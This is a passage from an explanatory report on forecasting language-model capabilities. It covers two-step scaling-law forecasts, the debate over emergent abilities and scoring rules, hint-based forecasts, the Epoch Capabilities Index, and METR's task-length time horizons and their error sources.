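The older method, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls traditional, has two steps. The forecaster first fits a scaling law to a set of models, which gives the expected loss for any amount of compute. The forecaster then fits a second curve, usually an S-curve, that relates the same models' benchmark scores to their losses. To predict a larger model's score, the forecaster reads its expected loss off the first curve and the score for that loss off the second. Some researchers use the loss on the benchmark's own questions and answers instead of the loss on general text.

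Using loss as an intermediate step lets researchers analyze models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, together. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

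Lukas Finnveden used this approach in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), working from OpenAI's published benchmark results for eight sizes of GPT-3. He fitted accuracy to loss and extrapolated the loss with the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. Fitting accuracy directly to compute would not have shown the best score possible with a given amount of compute, because all eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which was an inefficient use of compute. Most of the 11 task categories improved at similar, fairly steady rates. The exceptions included arithmetic and unscrambling words, where scores stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose very fast.

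Finnveden could not tell where the curves would bend without data from beyond the bend, so fitted both straight lines and S-curves. Finnveden expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90 percent and the S-curves to be, if anything, too pessimistic, and warned that both would become much less reliable the further they were extrapolated.

More models made it possible to measure the error of such forecasts. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), a study by David Owen, used 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen fitted the curves to the smaller models and compared the forecasts with the larger models' scores. For totals over many tasks, such as the average on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), the mean error was 6 percentage points over a tenfold increase in compute.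 Scores on single tasks were less predictable. The error was below 10 percent for more than half of them, but a few forecasts were far off.

Average scores across many tasks rise more smoothly than scores on single tasks, partly because tasks improve at different times. If each of 50 tasks jumped from 0 to 100 percent at a different amount of compute, the average would climb in steps of 2 points. A forecast of the average can therefore be accurate even when nobody can predict which task a model will master next. That forecast is less helpful to someone who needs to know about a particular ability, such as a dangerous one.

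Even for total scores, the amount of compute needed was very uncertain. Owen's central estimate was that models would match human performance on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for a 90 percent chance of matching it was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times as much.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The main objection to predicting large models' scores from those of small models is that some scores jump suddenly, as they do in arithmetic. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until the score jumped at 2 × 10^22 FLOP. For Google's LaMDA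 models, the jump came at 10^23 FLOP.

Flat scores can also lead people to give up on scaling too early. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later beat chance without the major design changes they had proposed.

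Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Suppose that an answer counts as correct only if every token in it is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of n tokens right with probability p^n. For a 50-token answer:

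- p = 0.90 gives 0.90^50, or about 0.5 percent
- p = 0.95 gives about 8 percent
- p = 0.99 gives about 60 percent

As the model improves gradually on each token, its score rises from almost zero to well over half. If developers train only a few models and space them widely, the rise looks like a sudden jump. Small tests make the rise look even sharper. For example, a model with a true success rate of 0.5 percent has a 61 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

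The same reasoning gives a formula for the score. A model that assigns probability p to the right token has a loss of −ln p on it. If the score is p^n, the probability of getting n tokens right, then −ln of the score is n times the loss per token. So if the loss per token follows a power law in compute, −ln of the score does too, which is the law the Apple team fitted directly. Going from p = 0.90 to p = 0.99 cuts the loss per token about tenfold, which would take about a thousandfold increase in compute if the exponent were one third.

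Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested how the scoring rule affects GPT-3 models' measured performance on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they marked each answer as simply right or wrong but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

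### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

Users often need a model's whole answer to be right, so even with a smoother measure, the forecaster still has to convert a prediction about tokens into a prediction about answers. If the forecast accuracy is 0.99 per token and the true figure is 0.98, the success rate on a 50-token answer is 36 percent, not the predicted 60 percent.

Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring rules and thought they only partly explained the jumps in scores. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved in small models while the scores stayed flat, but they could not predict from this the model size at which scores would begin to rise. They also pointed out that many jumps occur in classification tasks, where the model has to make a single choice rather than get a long string of tokens right.

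Du and colleagues found that their models performed at chance on MMLU, on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K and on two similar Chinese tests until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the threshold remained even when they measured the probability of the correct option, which can change gradually. A measure based on squared error improved earlier, but they argue that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. The 2.2 threshold depends on the text they used and how they split it into tokens, so a forecaster cannot apply it to another developer's models.

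Other evidence also suggests that some jumps are real. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several tasks where scores jump even under continuous measures, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. It also criticises one of the tests that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo applied to BIG-Bench. The test divides the total gain by the size of a typical step, so four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get 8.5, too low to count as emergence despite the clear jump from 20 to 90 percent.

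Chance can also affect a model's score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports experiments in which small models were trained on addition several times, each time from a different random starting point. The results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure. If larger models behave this way, a correct forecast of the average result could still match few training runs.

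The scoring rule probably explains most of the sharpness of the rise in scores in the published examples, but knowing this does not make it much easier to extrapolate from scores near zero. A forecaster with only those scores has little trend to fit, whether the later rise comes from a sudden change in the model or from gradual improvement that the test did not show.

### Irregular tasks

Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores closely followed a simple function of the loss, and 18 of their 46 tasks met that standard. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or rose suddenly. All the tasks came from an earlier study that used well-known training data and benchmarks.

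More tasks would count as predictable under a looser definition. Lourie and colleagues count sudden rises as irregular, although an S-curve may fit them well once the rise has begun. Some trends were also missing because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. For instance, scores on BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one study but a visible one in another, where the models' losses varied more.

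They also found that small choices in the experiment could change the shape of the curve from loss to score. Scores on a test of common-sense knowledge improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell in another, which gave the models fewer answer options and differed in other details. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one question-answering task, models trained on one collection of web text looked better or worse than models trained on another, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on computer code. We therefore cannot assume that a published curve will hold for a new model.

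Careful training may remove some of the irregularity. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters if researchers tune each model rigorously, though it advises care in extending them.

### One step or two

The two-step method can turn a small error in the predicted loss into a larger error in the predicted score. Suppose a score climbs from 20 to 80 percent while the loss falls from 2.05 to 1.95. Near the middle of that climb, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss, or half a percent, changes the predicted score by about 7 points.

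The Apple team compared the two methods on 12 benchmarks, using 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted their curves to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The direct method's predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 points in the worst case, GSM8K. In the head-to-head comparison, the average error was 1.5 points for the direct method and 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method.

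These results come from favorable conditions. The team left out scores less than 5 points above chance because scores that low disturbed the fit. They also held the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed in this test. When they trained on ordinary web text without the extra code and maths, scores on tasks in those subjects stayed at chance. A curve that predicts scores from compute applies to one mix of training data, and more compute does not make up for subjects missing from that mix.

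The two-step method can still work when researchers control the whole experiment. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests a design in which the model gains parameters during training. The paper uses small runs to forecast the loss on correct answers and the overall score of a model with 7.4 billion parameters. Training that model took eight times as much compute as the largest run used in the fit, and both results fell on the predicted curves.

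OpenAI had extrapolated further with GPT-4. According to the Apple team, OpenAI forecast the model's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with a thousandth of the compute. It also noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even where the average improved smoothly. The extrapolation is impressive, but it covered only one metric on one benchmark, and OpenAI had full knowledge of its own training recipe.

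### Written solutions and repeated attempts

Multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of what people want from models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied tasks on which a model must write out a solution. They used the openly available Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, the latter a set of competition problems. They measured the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

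They fitted the same kind of law as the Apple team, but with a floor, to progressively larger sets of models. Each time, they predicted the score of the model that used the most compute, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On GSM8K, forecasts became reliable once the fit included models that used at least about a hundredth of that compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the fit had to include models that used at least about a thirtieth.

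Even then, the error in −ln of the success rate levelled off at around 10 percent, with either one or 100 attempts. If the true success rate were 10 percent, the forecast would fall between about 8 and 13 percent. That is accurate enough to plan a training run, but not to tell which of two similar designs is better.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tried predicting success from the probability a model assigns to a correct reference solution. The constants in this version hardly changed when they fitted it to models with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target model. But its forecasts were no more accurate overall, and someone planning a new model would first have to predict that probability.

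### Learning the curve from other training runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast scores, since no single formula fits every task. They trained it on data from 144 runs with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. The network predicts the scores for the last 80 percent of a new run from the scores in the first 20 percent and the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in a sample of text.

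The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to the loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave the S-curves an unfair advantage by supplying the true future loss. The network's intervals were also fairly accurate. Those meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained 77.6 percent.

The network did better than versions that received only the average loss or no loss at all. This suggests that averaging loses useful information. Two models can have the same average loss while one is better at the tokens that matter for a task.

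The test included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, far larger than any in the training data. But the network was always given the first fifth of the run it was forecasting, so its forecasts extended only to about five times the compute already used. It can help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but it has not been shown to predict a model's performance before training starts.

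### Tasks on which small models score zero

The longest successful forecast of a benchmark score from near-zero results came in November 2026, in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made a benchmark easier by giving models part of the solution, so that even small models scored above zero. They showed the model the opening of a worked solution, showed it the whole solution with some words hidden, or blended the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger "teacher" model that had the solution.

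For every model, accuracy rose smoothly as the hints got stronger. A stronger hint also acted much like more compute. They could therefore fit all the results with one S-curve in the combined quantity

b₁C + b₂H + b₃

where C is the logarithm of compute, H is the strength of the hint, and the b's are fitted constants. One extra unit of hint is worth b₂/b₁ extra units of C. The formula also has a floor and a ceiling. To forecast a large model without help, they put in its compute and set H to zero.

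The main test was to predict the GSM8K score of the largest model in Delphi, the Marin project's family of models. That model was trained with 10^23 FLOP and scored 25.9 percent. Using the teacher method and models of at most 10^20 FLOP, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted its score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the target's compute, only reduced the error to 12 points. Fitted to just the three smallest models, the S-curve gave a prediction that was too high. When scores are near zero, an S-curve forecast can therefore be far off even for a tenfold increase in compute.

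Across several model families and three benchmarks, using hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest would score almost 100 percent on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. It scored 12 percent, and the forecast that used hints was off by 3 points.

The simpler hints did little for weak models. Most Delphi models scored at most 12 percent even with the first kind of hint in full, which was the entire worked solution without a direct statement of the answer. The teacher method solved this problem, but it needed repeated training runs and a suitable stronger model that splits text into the same tokens. With only one run at most sizes, the average error over different sets of small models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

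In the teacher method, strong hints push every model towards the teacher's own score, so the curve's fitted ceiling reflects the teacher. Delphi's largest model scored 25.9 percent, too far below any ceiling to test whether this matters. The large models also already existed, so the researchers could check each variant against a known answer. A published forecast for a model not yet trained would be stronger evidence.

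### When training methods change

All these tests compare models built in much the same way, but developers keep changing their methods. After training a base model, they also train it further to follow instructions or reason through problems. This post-training can raise scores greatly while adding little to the compute used in the forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues fitted S-curves to estimate the best attainable score for a given amount of compute in the main training stage, meaning the score that only 2 percent of post-trained models should exceed. They used thousands of openly available models and six benchmarks, then checked the curves against models released in the following months. On four benchmarks, the share of new models scoring below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. In difficult mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve.

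This is good evidence that the relation between compute and the best scores can hold for a few months. Zhang and colleagues tested only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so their result is not evidence about larger models.

Over longer periods, the bounds moved a lot. In a separate estimate by the same team, the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent for the earliest models in their data to 94 percent for the latest. Even on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test that was among the four benchmarks with stable bounds from one quarter to the next, the attainable score rose from 15 to 52 percent.

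If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a curve fitted today will underestimate the score of a model trained three years from now by as much as if the forecaster had ignored a 27-fold increase in compute. Most of the tests above extrapolate over a smaller increase than that. Forecasters can account for algorithmic progress by using effective compute, but their forecasts then depend on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain and may differ greatly between mathematics and general knowledge.

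### How many years ahead

The distances in these experiments can be converted into years with the growth rates for training compute discussed earlier.

| Increase in training compute | Years at fourfold growth | Years at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 100-fold | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 10,000-fold | 6.6 | 10 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 10 | 15 |

A forecast about two years ahead is reasonable for an average over many tasks, or for a single task whose score has already begun to rise smoothly. Work on written solutions, mostly in mathematics, gives some support to forecasts three to five years ahead. The successful predictions across a thousandfold increase in computing power are too few, and too concentrated on easily checked problems, to establish a general method.

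These times apply only if the training data, model design and testing method stay much the same. For the leading developers, that is already doubtful over two years. If these improve, scores will probably be higher than the curve predicts. If developers use the new compute for something other than the main training stage, a curve fitted to that stage may predict scores that are too high or too low.

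None of these experiments tests a forecast of scores over a decade of growth at either rate. Scores on any benchmark where today's models already do moderately well would probably reach their ceiling long before the decade ended, and the curve could then predict only that they would stay there.

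## How is progress tracked once benchmarks are solved?

The best models now get close to the maximum score on a new benchmark within a year or two, so no single benchmark gives forecasters a long trend. Epoch AI has responded by combining dozens of benchmarks into a single scale. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, which has no fixed maximum. Both methods can track progress for much longer than any one test, but only if people keep adding tasks that the best models fail.

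### How quickly scores rise

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the history of scores on the exam benchmark MMLU. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023. Scores rose only about 4 points over the next two years, and developers then stopped reporting them. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93 percent without cheating.

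Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, was designed to be harder than earlier benchmarks. Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025 and reported a best score of 8 percent. The leading score was about 25 percent by October 2025, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). Lee gives 44.7 percent for April 2026, and Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That model could use tools, which may account for part of the last rise.

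Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people can solve completely, have risen faster still. The best models scored under 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

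| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | 86.4% (2023) | About 3 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) | Under 2 years |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (November 2026) | 8 months |

These figures probably exaggerate how much faster models are improving, because test makers now look for questions that current models get wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions against the best models of the time. This filtering made the first scores low. A new model could have beaten those scores without being better overall if it failed on different questions.

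### Why there is little slope left to extend

On the logistic curve described earlier, the slope at a score s is

k × s × (1 − s)

On a logistic curve with steepness k, the score rises with ability at a rate of 0.25k at 50 percent and about 0.01k at 1 or 99 percent. The same small improvement in a model therefore adds only about a twenty-fifth as many points at 99 percent as at 50. Random error in the score also shrinks, but only by a factor of five, from about 1.6 points to 0.3 on a test of 1,000 questions. An estimate of the model's ability based on its score is therefore about five times as uncertain at 99 percent as at 50.

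Mistakes in the answer key add to the problem, because nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. If a model's score rises from 90 to 92 percent, it has moved more than twice as far along the curve with a ceiling of 93 percent as with a ceiling of 95. A score of zero gives only an upper limit on a model's ability, and a perfect score gives only a lower limit.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

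Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assigns each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises with capability. It differs between benchmarks and is low for those that mix very easy and very hard questions. The formula does not include release dates or training compute, so it does not assume that models improve over time.

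When the same model has taken several benchmarks, its scores show how their difficulties compare. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50 percent on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88 percent on the same benchmark, which puts it 2 units above A. B scores only 12 percent on the hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark's difficulty 2 units above B. If model C scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, C must be 4 units above A, although A and C never took the same benchmark.

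Ho and colleagues estimated all the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since such models do little to help place the benchmarks on a common scale.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that this increase would raise a score from 83 to 93 percent on WinoGrande, and from 31 to 79 percent on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2.

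The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this trend by three years and projected a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

To give that number a meaning, they compared capabilities with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The two measures agreed closely (R² = 0.85), and the fitted conversion was

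time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months, though the paper's main text gives five. The forecast horizon for October 2028 was 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the exponential magnifies small errors. An error of 0.2 units, about the spread among the ten best models at the time, doubles or halves the horizon.

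The single number also hides differences in what models do well. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that developers aim at different skills. They also think the formula overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all the scores on them come from the flat part of the curve. The ECI is therefore least reliable at the top of its range, where forecasters most need it.

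A more basic objection is that benchmarks can only rank models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a small increase in score could correspond to a huge gain in real ability or to almost none, so scores can't measure the speed of progress. This is a fair criticism of the claim that AI is improving at a constant rate. The ECI's trend is straight partly because of how a logistic curve spaces the models, and with a different curve the trend might not be straight.

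The objection matters less if the aim is to forecast scores. At 0.55 units a year, the best model's capability would rise from 2.65 to 3.20 in one year, and its score on a benchmark with difficulty 3 and slope 2 would rise from 33 to 60 percent. A forecaster can check that prediction without deciding what a unit of capability means.

Epoch AI publishes the index on a rescaled version of these units and keeps adding models. According to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), those two models rank highest. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The difference is only weak evidence that progress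 has sped up, because it is small and the two versions may use different data.

### Timing tasks with people

METR's measure starts from tasks that people have completed while being timed. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity for the original suite. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a slow financial program to run 30 times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

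METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made over 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run programs and use tools, and a program scores each attempt as a success or failure. The time the AI takes does not affect its horizon, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, and it cannot necessarily work alone for two hours. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task.

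### From success rates to a time horizon

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to this relationship:

p = σ(b(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, and h and b are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

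The same formula can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b). Solving for t gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For p = 0.8, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25. With h = 12 hours and an illustrative slope of b = 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. A model with an even chance of completing a 12-hour task therefore reaches 80 percent reliability, still a modest standard, only on tasks of up to about 1.2 hours. The table also shows results for a steeper slope.

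| Chance of success | Task length if b = 0.6 | Task length if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

The first column is close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The bottom row is not a real measurement for any model. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

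A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50 percent horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learned which tasks the model can handle, and gave it only those, could therefore do much better than 50 percent.

### Results from 2019 to 2026

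The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, but for models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

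In November 2026, METR released a new suite. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgment, on which models did worse (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a new doubling time of about 3.6 months.

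| Suite and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Version 1.1, since 2019 (original estimates for the oldest models) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Version 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Version 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 suite | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Version 1.1 alone gives growth estimates from 3.6-fold to 17-fold a year, depending on where the trend line starts. The most recent period has the fewest models, so its estimate is the easiest for one unusual model to change. A forecast that quotes a doubling time without the trend line's start date omits a choice that strongly affects the result.

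### What happens when the tasks run out

As models come close to solving an ordinary benchmark, the best models' scores bunch together near the maximum. A time horizon can keep rising, but its margin of error grows. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. If a model solved every task in the suite, its results would be consistent with an arbitrarily long horizon.

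METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how uncertain measurements become when a model nearly solves a benchmark. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate had been about 14.5 hours before METR corrected a small modelling mistake. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Many people saw a sudden acceleration because the previous leader, GPT-5.2, was only two months older and had half the horizon, but the interval was too wide to establish whether progress had sped up.

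METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite, released in January, as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the suite could no longer measure the best model.

Marcus replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite has plenty of room left if METR demands 80 percent success instead of 50. He is right that the suite still has harder tasks at that standard, since an 80 percent horizon of an hour or two falls well within its range. But the 80 percent horizon depends heavily on the fitted slope, which a few unexpected failures on easy tasks can change a lot.

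### Errors in the horizon itself

METR examined these weaknesses in March 2026 and concluded that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty, often accounting for a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven, because the model had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

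The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. A logistic curve with a steep slope predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. A few failures on these tasks force the fit to become flatter, which stretches the curve towards longer tasks and raises the 50 percent horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

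Task lengths are also uncertain, especially for the longest tasks. People had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 under timed conditions, and METR used estimates for the rest. It found that about 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Among the longest tasks, the errors skew toward overestimates, because a task is more likely to be in that group if its length was overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent.

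METR averages only the times from successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and then gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. This is similar in size to the previous correction but in the opposite direction, so it is hard to say whether the published horizons are too high or too low.

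METR's time horizons can also depend heavily on whose time it measures. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human testers were a very small and biased sample. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI models' results matched the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of a maintainer's work. METR itself compares its tasks to work given to a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project.

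Task length would be an imperfect measure of difficulty even if the times were measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 AI models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Their curve predicts success on unseen tasks better than METR's. It implies that a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth in the horizon is therefore a poor guide to how fast models' underlying ability was improving while their horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes.

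### Why the doubling time is more reliable

Many of these errors affect the horizon much more than its growth rate. If METR overstated every task's length by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise how METR converts success rates into horizons, do not dispute the exponential growth.

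Errors that differ between short and long tasks can distort the trend more. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using other people's estimates of task length. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. They suspect that the estimates were too low for the easier tasks, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

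An error in the lengths of the longest tasks has the same effect. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 6.7 times in two years. If one of those doublings came only from overstating those lengths, the true doubling time would be 4.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its stronger testers to the harder tasks, which would cause a bias of this kind.

Uncertainty about a model's time horizon makes forecast dates uncertain too. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a forecast that starts from the low end reaches any later milestone 13 months after one that starts from the high end. If it doubles every seven months, the gap is more than two years. The doubling time matters more for more distant milestones.

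### The cost of longer tasks

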